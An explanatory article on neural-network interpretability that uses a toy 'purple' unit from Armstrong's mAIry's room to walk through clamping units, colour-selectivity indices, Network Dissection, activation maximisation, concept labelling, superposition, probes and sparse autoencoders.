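# Finding a neural network's unit for a concept and activating it directly

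## What does it mean to find a concept's unit and switch it on?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through many small calculations. A unit, also called a node or neuron, performs one of these calculations. Some units respond to things that people have names for, such as a colour. Researchers look for these units to learn what a network has picked up from its training, and they switch them on and off to check that they have found the right ones. In *mAIry's room* (2019), a thought experiment about an AI that has never seen purple, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong raised the less familiar question of whether a network could switch on its own unit for a colour when nothing of that colour is in front of it.

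mAIry is an AI counterpart of Mary, the colour scientist who grew up in a grey room in a well-known philosophical argument. It knows everything about light, cameras and how neural networks interpret concepts. It knows that "seeing purple" means that a certain node in its own network passes a threshold. It can identify that node and predict perfectly which stimuli would activate it, but the node has never been active.

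Armstrong describes two ways mAIry could change that. With full powers of self-modification, it could set the node directly, which he likens to brain surgery on oneself. With lesser powers, it might trigger some lower-level neurons that have a similar effect further up, which he likens to self-hypnosis or a self-induced dream of purple. If it can do neither, it has to wait until it sees a purple flower.

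Armstrong starts from a "pattern of activation" and then explicitly simplifies it to one node. Real networks often spread a concept over many units, but one node is a good place to begin because anyone can work through it by hand.

### A purple unit on paper

A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a stored number called a weight and adds up the results. It then adds another stored number, the bias, and passes the total through a simple function, commonly one that replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. The output is the unit's activation. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, explain the bias as a threshold, where the unit stays at zero if the evidence falls short and otherwise outputs only the excess.

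Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as input. Training sets the weights and biases, which normally stay fixed afterwards, while the activations change with every input. Nobody assigns concepts to units. Donner and colleagues caution that networks find patterns in data, and that people later recognise some of those patterns as features.

Suppose the input is one pixel with a red, a green and a blue value, R, G and B, each between 0 and 1. A purple unit N could then be:

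N = max(0, R + B − 2G − 1.0)

The weights are 1 for red, 1 for blue and −2 for green, and the bias is −1.0.

| Pixel | R, G, B | Total before the cut at zero | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 0.7, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pure red | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pure blue | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grey | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| White | 1, 1, 1 | −1.0 | 0 |

The detector is crude, since it outputs 0.2 for a hot pink of (1.0, 0.2, 0.6) and 0 for a dark purple of (0.3, 0, 0.4). But it shows why Armstrong picked purple. He writes that with red or blue, it is unclear whether "seeing" the colour concerns the brain or the cones in the eye. The toy camera likewise has red and blue channels but no purple one, so purple first appears as a single number at N.

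We can add a later unit, S = max(0, 10N − 2), and have the network print the word "purple" whenever S is above zero. That happens when N passes 0.2, the threshold in Armstrong's story. The purple pixel gives N = 0.3 and S = 1.0, so the word appears. The grey pixel gives N = 0 and S = 0, so the word doesn't appear.

Next, we keep the grey pixel in place and overwrite N with 0.3. Researchers call this clamping, which means fixing a unit at a chosen value whatever the input. S again comes to 10 × 0.3 − 2 = 1.0, and the network prints "purple" even though the pixel is grey. Adding any number of further layers would not change this, as long as they get their information about the pixel only through N. They would do the same arithmetic as for a purple pixel, because 0.3 is the same number whether it came from a purple pixel or from clamping.

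That condition matters because real networks have many paths from input to output. Suppose another unit simply passes on the green value, which is 0.1 for the purple pixel and 0.5 for the grey one. Clamping N to 0.3 while the camera points at grey doesn't change that unit, so a later unit that reads both receives 0.3 from N and 0.5 from green. No pixel could produce that pair, because R and B would have to add up to 2.3 and they cannot exceed 2. Armstrong's other route avoids the mismatch. If we set the three lowest units to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.8 while the camera points at grey, N computes 0.3 and the green path carries the matching 0.1. Setting the node changes only that number and what depends on it, whereas triggering the lower units can reproduce the whole state that a purple pixel would have caused.

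To call N the purple unit, we need to show that it responds to purple and that it affects the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, says a neuron corresponds to the word "blue" if its activation is large whenever the word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and if manipulating it also shifts the output towards or away from blue things. The survey splits the causal condition into necessity and sufficiency. To test necessity, researchers remove the component and see whether the behaviour disappears. To test sufficiency, they copy its activation from a run that contains the concept into a run that doesn't, and see whether the behaviour appears. N passes both tests, since holding it at 0 while the pixel is purple makes the word "purple" disappear, and copying its activation of 0.3 into the grey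 run makes the word appear.

Most of the networks in this field are now transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, and they contain units of just this form. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers at each token's position. This list is the residual stream. It begins as a numerical code for the token, and every layer reads from it and adds its own results:

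residual stream after layer ℓ = code for the token + everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added

Some of those additions come from attention, which moves information between positions. Others come from blocks of units that work like N, with the residual stream in place of the pixel. When one of these units has an activation of 0.3, it adds 0.3 times a fixed list of numbers to the stream, and all later layers can use the sum. Clamping a unit in a language model therefore means forcing it to make this addition when the text would not have activated it.

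### Five tasks that the story runs together

mAIry finds its node, recognises it, sets it and learns from the result, all in a few sentences. These achievements call for different abilities, and a system can have one without the others.

Locating the unit from outside requires access to the network's internals. The usual method is to present many inputs and record which units respond. One can also try to identify the unit from its weights. N's weights are 1, −2 and 1, but a reader needs to know that the middle channel is green to recognize N as the unit for purple. Without the labels, the weights show only that the unit's activation rises with two channels and falls with the third.

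Language models have begun to read weights in this way. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network, without access to tools. The model correctly identified the game as Breakout, with 99% confidence. Ahmed (2026) points out in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that the prompt had stated what each input channel represented.

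Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers without the class names. One classifier sorted photographs into ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals, and the model correctly found this split in the last layer. Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to different output positions. The model still grouped the right outputs together, but it misidentified every pair of classes it went on to interpret because it assumed the dataset's usual order. These were mostly single runs on one model, but they show that a model can correctly identify a network's structure and still be wrong about what its parts mean, and mAIry needs the meaning. Both models were also reading networks other than their own.

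Activating a unit from outside requires write access to the network, but no understanding of what the unit represents. An engineer could also identify the unit that represents the concept and have no way to change its activation.

Recognising the unit from inside is harder to define. Armstrong's statement that mAIry can identify the node "within itself" has two readings. mAIry might inspect a file of its own weights, as an engineer would, but that is still locating the unit from outside. Or mAIry might tell from its own running activity that the purple node, and no other, is on. Barez and colleagues call the general form of this second idea the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that under the right prompting, a model can access internal variables that an observer could not reliably recover from its behaviour. They judge such access possible for certain tasks in favourable conditions,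 but neither universal nor reliable.

Activating the unit from inside means that the network's own processing raises N. This is control, whereas recognition is monitoring. A person can monitor something without controlling it, as when they notice a racing heart but cannot slow it. The toy network cannot control N, because N depends only on the pixel. To control N, a network would at least need another path to it, starting from a memory, an instruction or an earlier step of its own reasoning.

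Armstrong uses a separate true-or-false marker for the learning that follows, which records whether the weight changes that a first sight of purple would cause have taken place. The toy example shows why he needs one. Under the usual training rule, a weight changes in proportion to the activation that arrives through it, so the weight of 10 between N and S cannot change while N stays at 0. If N reaches 0.3 for the first time, with an error signal of 1 at S and a step size of 0.1, that weight changes by 0.1 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.03.

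Whether the weights leading into N change depends on how N is activated. Showing the network a purple pixel or triggering the lower units changes them, but clamping N does not, because a clamped value no longer depends on those weights. A mAIry that only forced its node to 0.3 would therefore end up with slightly different weights from one that had seen the flower. Armstrong's fully self-modifying mAIry avoids this difference because it can also write in the missing weight changes.

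There may also be no learning at all. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical arrangement, in which a system acquires its abilities in training, before release. Newer methods update weights or a stored memory during use, but ordinary computation during use usually leaves the system unchanged after it answers. In a model that stays unchanged, Armstrong's marker would still read false even if the purple unit went on and off a thousand times.

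Language models can also control their internal activity without changing their weights. Ji-An and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people learn to regulate a signal recorded from their own brains. Human training takes hours or days, long enough for connections between neurons to change, whereas the language models worked only from examples in their prompt, with their weights fixed.

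### What "without external input" can mean

A transformer needs an input to compute anything, because its residual stream starts from a token's embedding. So "without external input" has to mean that the input lacks something, and there are two candidates for what is missing.

On the weaker reading, nothing in the input shows the concept. Suppose a model is shown a grey square and told to "think of purple". If its purple unit becomes more active, that isn't because it sees purple. But the instruction contains the word "purple", and a model trained on text will have many parts that respond to that word.

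The stronger reading requires that nothing name the concept. Deleting the word isn't enough, since a mention of ripe plums would evoke the concept nearly as well. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) offer a workable test in *In-Context Neurofeedback*: an observer who has only the model's input and output texts must be unable to recover the target concept. They argue that the experiments of Ji-An and colleagues fail this test. In those experiments, models saw sentences with labels derived from their own activations, for instance on a scale from morally bad to morally good, and then had to write a sentence that matched a given label. Anyone reading the examples could guess what the labels tracked and write a matching sentence.

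A language model's output adds to the problem because each word it produces becomes input. A model that writes "purple" has given itself an external cue. Aoki and colleagues prevented this by requiring the model to write the same fixed sentence on each of 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score computed from its activations and had to try to raise it, with no hint of what it measured. The score is still input and carries information about the target, but it doesn't contain the target's name. Across four models and three sets of sentences, any control the models showed over the score was small and inconsistent.

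mAIry's room needs only the weaker reading. What mAIry lacks is the sight of purple; it has the word, the physics and the wiring diagram.

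## How do researchers find a neuron that responds to a perceptual concept?

The toy unit N has named input channels, but most neurons in a trained image network take their input from many other neurons, which nobody has named. Researchers therefore start with a neuron's responses to thousands of images and look for what the images that produce the strongest responses have in common.

### Taking the colour away

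To test whether a neuron responds to colour, researchers collect the image patches that activate it most, convert them to grey and run them through the network again. The neuron loses its activation if it depended on the colour and keeps it if it responded to shape or texture.

Rafegas and Vanrell (2017), in *Color Representation in CNNs*, took the idea of a selectivity index from physiology, where researchers measure how selectively single cells respond. Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022), in *Planckian Jitter*, give the formula for the colour selectivity index, which they credit to a later paper by Rafegas and Vanrell:

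index = 1 − (summed activation on the grey versions) / (summed activation on the coloured originals)

Suppose a neuron's top three patches give activations of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and their grey versions give 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The index is then 1 − 1.5/2.5 = 0.4. Zini and colleagues call a neuron highly colour-selective if its index is above 0.25 and basically colour-blind if it is below 0.1. N has an index of 1, the maximum for a unit like it, because red, green and blue are equal in any grey pixel, so N's total is then always −1.0.

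Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, counted the colour neurons in VGG-M, an image classifier with five convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, so each neuron responds to its pattern wherever it occurs. They averaged up to 100 of each neuron's top patches into one picture. Their index in this study was an angle instead of a ratio, measured between the picture's main colour axis and the black-to-white axis. Top patches of many different colours average out to grey, which gives a low score.

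About 40% of the neurons in the first layer were colour-selective, about 30% in the second and about 20% in the deeper ones. But the layers grow from 96 neurons in the first to 512 in each of the last three, so the number of colour-selective neurons per layer rises from about 38 to about 100.

Neurons also respond to different features at different depths. Rafegas and Vanrell describe early neurons that contrast opposite colours, then neurons that respond to a single region of the colour circle, and deeper neurons that respond to colour and shape together. For instance, one neuron in the fourth layer of VGG-M responds to red mushrooms. Someone looking for a purple unit would therefore do best to search soon after the first layer, since a deeper neuron may respond only to a purple object of a particular shape, such as a flower.

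The index does not identify the colour, since a green detector can score as high as N. Bianco (2025), in *Enhancing color selectivity in foundation models for downstream color vision tasks*, also measured which hues neurons respond to, using images of handwritten digits in ten evenly spaced colours. In ResNet-18, a classifier of the same general kind as VGG-M, the colour-selective neurons responded to an average of 90 degrees of the colour circle. In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, neurons with a single range of hues covered between 135 and 180 degrees on average. A range that wide around purple would include a good deal of pink and blue. Many of the transformers' colour neurons had two ranges, usually far apart on the circle.

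Bianco classed 7 of ResNet-18's 512 final features (1.4%) as colour-selective, compared with about 26% in vision transformers and 10% in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels. The 1.4% is not comparable with the 20% in VGG-M, because Bianco requires a feature's activation to fall by more than 75% when the colour is removed, whereas Zini and colleagues set the cut-off at 25%. Another 64% of ResNet-18's features lost between 10% and 75% of their activation.

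Training also affects how many colour-selective neurons a network has. Developers often distort the colours of training images at random so that the network learns to rely on shape. Zini and colleagues found far fewer colour-selective neurons in a network trained this way, and the network also relied little on colour. When they turned flower photographs grey, its accuracy dropped only from 92.7% to 89.5%. Accuracy fell from 89.0% to 21.4% in a network whose training images had varied in colour only as they would under realistic changes of lighting.

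### Matching the neuron to labelled regions

The colour index tests one property that a researcher has chosen in advance. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares a neuron with about 1,200 concepts, including colours, materials and objects. It uses a collection of images called Broden, in which annotators have marked the pixels that belong to each concept. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) calls Network Dissection perhaps the first automated method for describing individual neurons of vision models in words.

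A convolutional neuron produces a map of activations, one for each position in the image. Network Dissection turns this map into a pattern of on and off by applying a threshold, and then compares the pattern with the region that carries each label. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (area where the neuron is on and the label applies) / (area where at least one of the two holds)

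A score of 1 means the two regions coincide exactly, and 0 means they never overlap. The concept with the highest score over all the images becomes the neuron's label.

Suppose we apply N to every pixel of a small picture. A purple flower covers 12 pixels, a hot-pink flower covers 3, and the rest is grass. Three of the purple pixels are in shadow, and N is 0 for dark purple. With a threshold of 0.1, N is on for the 9 bright purple pixels and the 3 pink ones. We then add a second picture, which shows a scarf with 20 bright purple pixels.

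| Pictures | Label | Pixels where both hold | Pixels where at least one holds | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers only | purple | 9 | 15 | 0.60 |
| Flowers only | flower | 12 | 15 | 0.80 |
| Flowers and scarf | purple | 29 | 35 | 0.83 |
| Flowers and scarf | flower | 12 | 35 | 0.34 |

With only the first picture, N would get the label "flower". Adding the scarf changes the label to "purple", even though N stays the same. A label therefore depends on the images as well as the neuron, and it can only be one of the concepts that the annotators marked. A later method, Compositional Explanations, allows more labels by combining the marked concepts with logical operators, so a neuron could get a label such as "purple and not flower".

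### Building an image that activates the neuron

Activation maximisation needs no collection of images. It starts from an arbitrary image, works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron, and changes the pixels in the direction that raises the activation. It then repeats this many times. The update rule is gradient ascent:

new image = old image + η × (gradient of the activation with respect to the image)

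Here η is a small step size. We have to apply the rule to N's total before the cut at zero, because N itself stays at 0 around grey and has a gradient of zero there. The gradient of the total is the list of weights: 1 for red, −2 for green and 1 for blue. Starting from a grey pixel of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) with η = 0.1, the first step gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.6) and raises the total from −1.0 to −0.4. The second gives (0.7, 0.1, 0.7) and a total of 0.2. After five steps, with all values held between 0 and 1, the pixel is (1, 0, 1) and N is 1.0.

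That colour is a glaring magenta, much more intense than the purple of (0.7, 0.1, 0.8) from the toy example. The procedure finds what activates a neuron most strongly, which can differ from what usually activates it. In a deep network, the gradient also changes at every step, and the search can end in patterns that people cannot recognise. Rafegas and colleagues list remedies that researchers have tried, such as penalising extreme pixel values, favouring the statistics of natural images, and searching only among pictures that a trained image generator can produce.

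mAIry could also use activation maximisation to predict what would activate a node that has never been active, since the method needs only the network. But this complicates the thought experiment, because the search runs each candidate image through the network. In our example, N is already active after the second step, before any camera has pointed at something purple.

### Letting other models write the description

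Most recent methods use another model to label neurons. MILAN used a model trained to write free-form descriptions of image regions. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text fits a picture, so it can compare a neuron's responses with any list of words and needs no marked pixels. Describe-and-Dissect has language models write a detailed description from the images that activate a neuron most. MAIA lets a language model run its own experiments. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, it can look at the images that activate a neuron most, generate new ones and edit existing ones. For instance, it could recolour a purple flower to test whether the neuron responds to the flower or the colour.

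Researchers also study CLIP because some of its neurons, called multimodal neurons, activate strongly for a photograph of something, a drawing of it and its written name. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) note that these neurons resemble certain human neurons, and ask whether CLIP has any for colours.

The researchers first repeated the grey-image test on the part of CLIP that processes pictures. The share of colour-selective neurons was slightly lower than in ordinary object classifiers. The hues those neurons respond to closely followed the hues in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a correlation of 0.965. More neurons therefore tend to respond to colours that are common in photographs than to rare ones.

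Researchers cannot use photographs alone to distinguish a neuron that responds only to the colour purple from one that also responds to its name. Arias and colleagues therefore made 495,000 images in which a colour word appears in letters of a different colour, on a background of a third colour. They could then sort the neurons by what the images that activated each one most had in common. Some neurons responded to a colour whether it was in the letters or the background, some to any written word, and some to one particular colour word in letters of any colour. A multimodal neuron for purple had to respond to purple letters, a purple background and the word "purple".

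They found such neurons in earlier layers than the multimodal neurons of previous studies, which had mostly represented more abstract concepts. These neurons were few compared with the many that respond to text. They also used the same images for a Stroop test, a psychological test in which people must name the ink colour of a colour word and ignore the word's meaning. With a white background, CLIP gave the ink colour for only 16.7% of the images and the written word for 81.1%. With a coloured background, it gave the ink colour for 2.4%, the word for 59.5% and the background colour for 38.0%.

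The colour selectivity index can misclassify a neuron like this. If the neuron's top patches are photographs of the word "purple", turning them grey barely changes its activation, so the index would class it as insensitive to colour even though it responds to purple in every form. In the thought experiment, if mAIry's node were multimodal, a grey card with the word "purple" on it could activate the node, so its activation would no longer show that mAIry had seen the colour.

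### Testing the label on new images

These methods mostly derive a label from the images that activate a neuron most, but every neuron has such images, even one that responds weakly to everything. Researchers can test a label by using it to predict how the neuron will respond to new images. If a neuron represents purple, for example, new pictures of purple things should activate it.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, build this test into the labelling. They first drop neurons without a clear peak, keeping only those whose 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times their median. For each neuron, they take the top 20 images and crop them to the region that activates it. They then sort the crops into clusters, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and use CLIP to choose two candidate concepts for each cluster. Finally, they use an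 image generator to make new pictures of each concept and measure the activation rate, which is the share of these pictures that push the neuron above the level that only 1% of ordinary images reach.

The check catches labels that are plausible but wrong. For one neuron in ResNet-18, the images that activated it most suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Only 26% of the generated images of beards activated the neuron strongly, compared with 98% of those of curly coats.

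In ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, labels from the full method had a mean activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, 51.5% for Describe-and-Dissect and 45.0% for Network Dissection. The comparison favors the full method, which discards labels that score below its own average and then averages the rest. Without that step it scored 72.9%. Without the selection and clustering either, it scored 45.6%, less than CLIP-Dissect. The labels that the full method keeps therefore predict well, but many neurons end up without a label.

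The image generator's biases also affect the test. If the generator tends to draw purple things as flowers, a neuron that responds to flowers could be mistaken for one that responds to purple. The activation rate fell to 75.5% on a network trained on satellite images, which look quite unlike the generator's pictures, although CLIP-Dissect's rate fell further, to 43.2%. Ji and colleagues also concentrated on the layer just before the output, where neurons tend to respond to things like coats and eyes. Plain colour detectors are more common near the input.

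### Would another set of images give the same label?

The flower and scarf examples showed that a neuron's label can change with the pictures used. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how often this happens. They made 100 new datasets by picking images from the original at random with replacement, and labelled the same ResNet-50 neurons on each. For each neuron, they then listed the most frequent labels until the list covered at least 95 of the 100 runs. The list has a single concept when the label is stable and grows longer as the label becomes less stable.

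Network Dissection gave more consistent and concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect, which produced a wider variety, including abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more consistent because it uses the location of the activation within the image. CLIP-Dissect sometimes found concepts that Network Dissection missed.

They also worked out how far a measured score can stray from the true one, meaning the score over all the images from which the sample came. For many of the usual scores, the margin has the form

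margin = √( ln(2C/δ) / (2n) )

where C is the number of candidate concepts and δ is the accepted chance of an error. If the score is simply how often the neuron and the label agree, n is the number of images. For IoU, n includes only the images in which the neuron is on or the concept is present. With 1,000 candidate concepts, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 images that all count, the margin is 0.02. If only 500 of them count, as might happen with an uncommon colour, it grows to 0.10. The chosen label's true score can be lower than the best label's by up to twice the margin, so an apparent lead of 0.15 for "purple" over "flower" would not settle the matter.

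More images of the same kind shrink this margin, but they cannot correct a skewed collection. If every purple thing in the dataset is a flower, every resampled dataset has the same flaw, and N gets the label "flower" 100 times out of 100. Stability and prediction are therefore separate requirements, and a label should meet both.

Comparing thousands of neurons with hundreds of concepts will also produce some good matches by chance. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, tested for this in a network that predicts outcomes for emergency patients. Its 24 layers have 192 neurons each, and with 660 diagnoses as concepts that makes about three million pairs. They scored how strongly each neuron's activation was associated with each diagnosis, and what share of the neuron's total association with all the diagnoses that one made up. They then repeatedly shuffled the patients' diagnoses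 to find the scores expected by chance. Fewer than 1% of the neurons scored higher than chance on both measures. The percentage may well differ for perceptual concepts such as colours, which are plainly visible in the input, but the same shuffling would work with image labels.

### Neurons that respond to something missing

A label based on top images can also miss the concepts that lower a neuron's activation. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied neurons that encode the absence of a concept, meaning their activation falls when that concept is added to the input. N is one of these neurons. It outputs 1.0 for a pixel of (1, 0, 1) and 0 when we add green to make the pixel white. Such a neuron needs a negative connection from the missing concept and something else that activates it, which for N is red and blue.

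Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to separate images that contain a green pixel from images that don't. The output for "no green" learned the same arrangement as N, with a positive weight from a channel for red and blue and a negative weight from a channel for green. The patches that most activated this output contained no green. Someone who looked only at those patches would think the output detects red or blue, and would miss that the answer depends only on green.

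To fix this, they also look for the images that activate the neuron least. They have to read the total before negative values are set to zero, because afterwards every suppressing image gives 0. They can also build such an image by running activation maximisation with a minus sign in front of η. For N, this ends at pure green, (0, 1, 0), with a total of −3.0.

To see whether larger networks also encode absences, researchers took the 100 images that most activated each neuron in the last layer before the classifier. They pasted a small patch into a corner of each image and measured the mean activation again. They also tested a random patch to control for the disruption that any pasted patch causes.

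| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

The drop is large in the two convolutional networks and smaller in the transformer. Hesse and colleagues also tested neurons that Compositional Explanations had labelled as "not" some concept. Pasting in a patch of that concept lowered the activation no more than a random patch did. A "not" in those labels therefore means only that the neuron is rarely active where the concept appears, not that the concept suppresses it.

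The classifiers seem to use the absence of features to tell similar things apart. One neuron that responds to Border Collies is suppressed by features of the Leonberger, another breed. Absences can also hide a bias. Hesse and colleagues put a colourful patch into every harmless case in a set of skin photographs, and the network learned to rely on it. A standard correction stopped the network from treating the patch as a sign of harmlessness, but it still treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer. When the researchers put patches into the malignant cases instead, the network recognised only 17% of them. Correcting for the absence as well raised this to 43%.

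*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) studies what activates and what suppresses neurons in the visual system of macaque monkeys, using digital twins, which are computer models fitted to the responses of real neurons. For each neuron, the procedure writes detailed captions for the images that activate it most and least, then uses them to propose a description of what activates the neuron and another of what suppresses it. It then generates new images from both descriptions and checks the response. In V4, a visual area in which many cells respond to colour and shape, the activating images drove 96.1% of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. The suppressing images drove 97.6% below the 5th percentile, compared with about 10% for random images. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the descriptions of what activates a neuron worked equally well, but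 what suppresses it was harder to put into words.

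## What if no single neuron stands for the concept?

Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Barez and colleagues count a neuron as polysemantic only if inputs showing two different concepts both produce a large activation and changing that activation affects behaviour connected with both. If one neuron responds to purple and to wheels, an engineer can't tell from a high activation which of them is in the picture, and clamping the neuron would push the network towards both words.

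The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons because concepts share neurons. A concept then corresponds to a direction, a particular mixture of activations across the layer.

### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and the network has to represent purple, wheels and flowers. Each concept adds its own pair of numbers to the layer's activations when it is present:

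purple = (0.5, 0.87)  wheel = (0.5, −0.87)  flower = (−1, 0)

Activations can be negative here, as they can in the residual stream. The three directions are 120 degrees apart, which is as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. The first neuron is polysemantic because it gives 0.5 for either purple or a wheel.

We measure how much purple an activation contains by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the purple direction and adding the results. For a purple wall, this gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, or about 1.0.

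| Picture | Activations | Purple reading | Wheel reading | Flower reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple wall | (0.5, 0.87) | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Grey wheel | (0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| White flower | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Purple wheel | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Purple flower | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Purple wheel and a flower | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings of −0.5 in the first three rows are interference. For example, the purple wall lowers the wheel reading even though it is unrelated to wheels. This does no harm if a later unit replaces negative values with zero. But when purple and a wheel occur together, both readings fall to 0.5, and when all three concepts occur together, they cancel out and leave the same activations as an empty picture. Superposition therefore works only if few of the concepts are present at once.

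Real layers have far more room. Two random directions in a residual stream of 4,096 numbers typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016, compared with 0.5 in the toy layer. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, state the general hypothesis. An activation h is a sum

h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

with many more directions v than h has numbers. Only a few of the strengths f differ from zero at any one time, and any two directions overlap by no more than a small amount.

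Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has enough of them for every concept, so finding polysemantic neurons doesn't prove that the network had too few.

Another reason to look for directions in the residual stream is that no operation acts on its numbers one at a time. We could rotate the stream's whole coordinate system, adjust the weights to match, and get the same outputs, so we have no particular reason to expect a single number in it to stand for a concept. Inside a block of units like N, by contrast, the cut at zero acts on each unit separately, which makes concepts more likely to line up with single units. The fixed list of numbers that a unit like N adds to the stream is already a direction.

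### Subtracting one average from another

The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations for inputs that contain the concept, average them for inputs that don't, and subtract:

direction = (mean with the concept − mean without it) / (length of this difference)

We can try this on the toy layer with three purple pictures and three others.

- With purple: wall (0.5, 0.87), wheel (1, 0), flower (−0.5, 0.87). The mean is (0.33, 0.58).
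- Without purple: grey wall (0, 0), wheel (0.5, −0.87), flower (−1, 0). The mean is (−0.17, −0.29).

The difference is (0.5, 0.87), which is exactly the purple direction. Wheels and flowers drop out because they are equally common in both groups.

If the only purple things in the collection are flowers and the comparison pictures are all grey walls, the difference is (−0.5, 0.87). A purple wall and a white flower then both score 0.5 along this direction. The method picks out everything that differs on average between the two groups, whether or not the researcher intended it.

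A version of this method for language models needs only the concept's name. In the 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used an earlier recipe. They gave the model the prompt "Tell me about {concept}", recorded the residual stream just before the answer began, and subtracted the mean of the recordings for 100 other concepts. This removes what all such prompts share, such as the request for an explanation. The result for "purple" represents a model about to talk about purple, so it may include associations such as lavender or royalty. A picture of something purple wouldn't necessarily produce the same direction.

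For pictures, one can average over images instead. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) did this for six colours, including purple, in three models that take both images and text. They drew single coloured shapes in many positions, averaged the activations for each colour and subtracted the overall mean.

### Training a probe

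A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to tell whether a concept is present. The usual kind computes

probability of purple = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the bias b until the probabilities fit the labels, and w then serves as the concept direction.

A probe learns the direction that best separates the two groups, which may not be the direction the concept adds to the activations. For example, in a different pair of neurons, purple might add 1 to the first and nothing to the second, while brightness adds the same amount to both. A dim purple patch gives (2, 1) and a bright grey one gives (3, 3). If brightness is balanced across the two groups, the difference of means is (1, 0). Its dot product with the activations is 2 for the purple patch and 3 for the grey one, so the grey patch appears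 more purple. A probe would learn something like (1, −1), which cancels the brightness and gives 1 for the purple patch and 0 for the grey one.

The probe detects purple better here, but its direction poorly describes how purple changes the activations. Adding (1, −1) to them would lower the second neuron's activation, which purple never does.

Savietto and colleagues compared the two kinds of direction by using each to change the colour a model reported. For each of 60 photographs of coloured objects, they removed the component of the model's activations along the direction for the object's real colour and added an equally strong component along the direction for another colour. They then asked the model what colour the object was. The table gives the share of trials in which it named the new colour.

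| Direction from | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Averages | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

The comparison isn't quite even, because the probes were trained on crowded scenes and also had to learn which parts of the image to weigh, while the averages came from pictures of single shapes. But the model clearly doesn't rely on a direction for colour if that direction works in under 4% of trials, however well it sorts the training pictures.

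### Letting a second network choose the directions

Averages and probes both require someone to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation h as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. An encoder turns h into a long list of strengths z, most of them zero, and a decoder multiplies each strength by its direction and adds up the results. Training minimises

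‖h − Dz‖² + λ · (sum of the strengths in z)

where the columns of D are the directions, each of length 1, and the strengths are never negative. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. The dictionary usually has several times as many directions as h has numbers, so it has room for concepts in superposition.

The penalty makes the SAE underestimate strengths. Suppose an activation contains purple at strength 1 and nothing else. The SAE's estimate z then minimises (1 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the estimate is 0.9 instead of 1. Researchers call this shrinkage. Newer designs avoid it, for instance by keeping only the k largest strengths and dropping the penalty.

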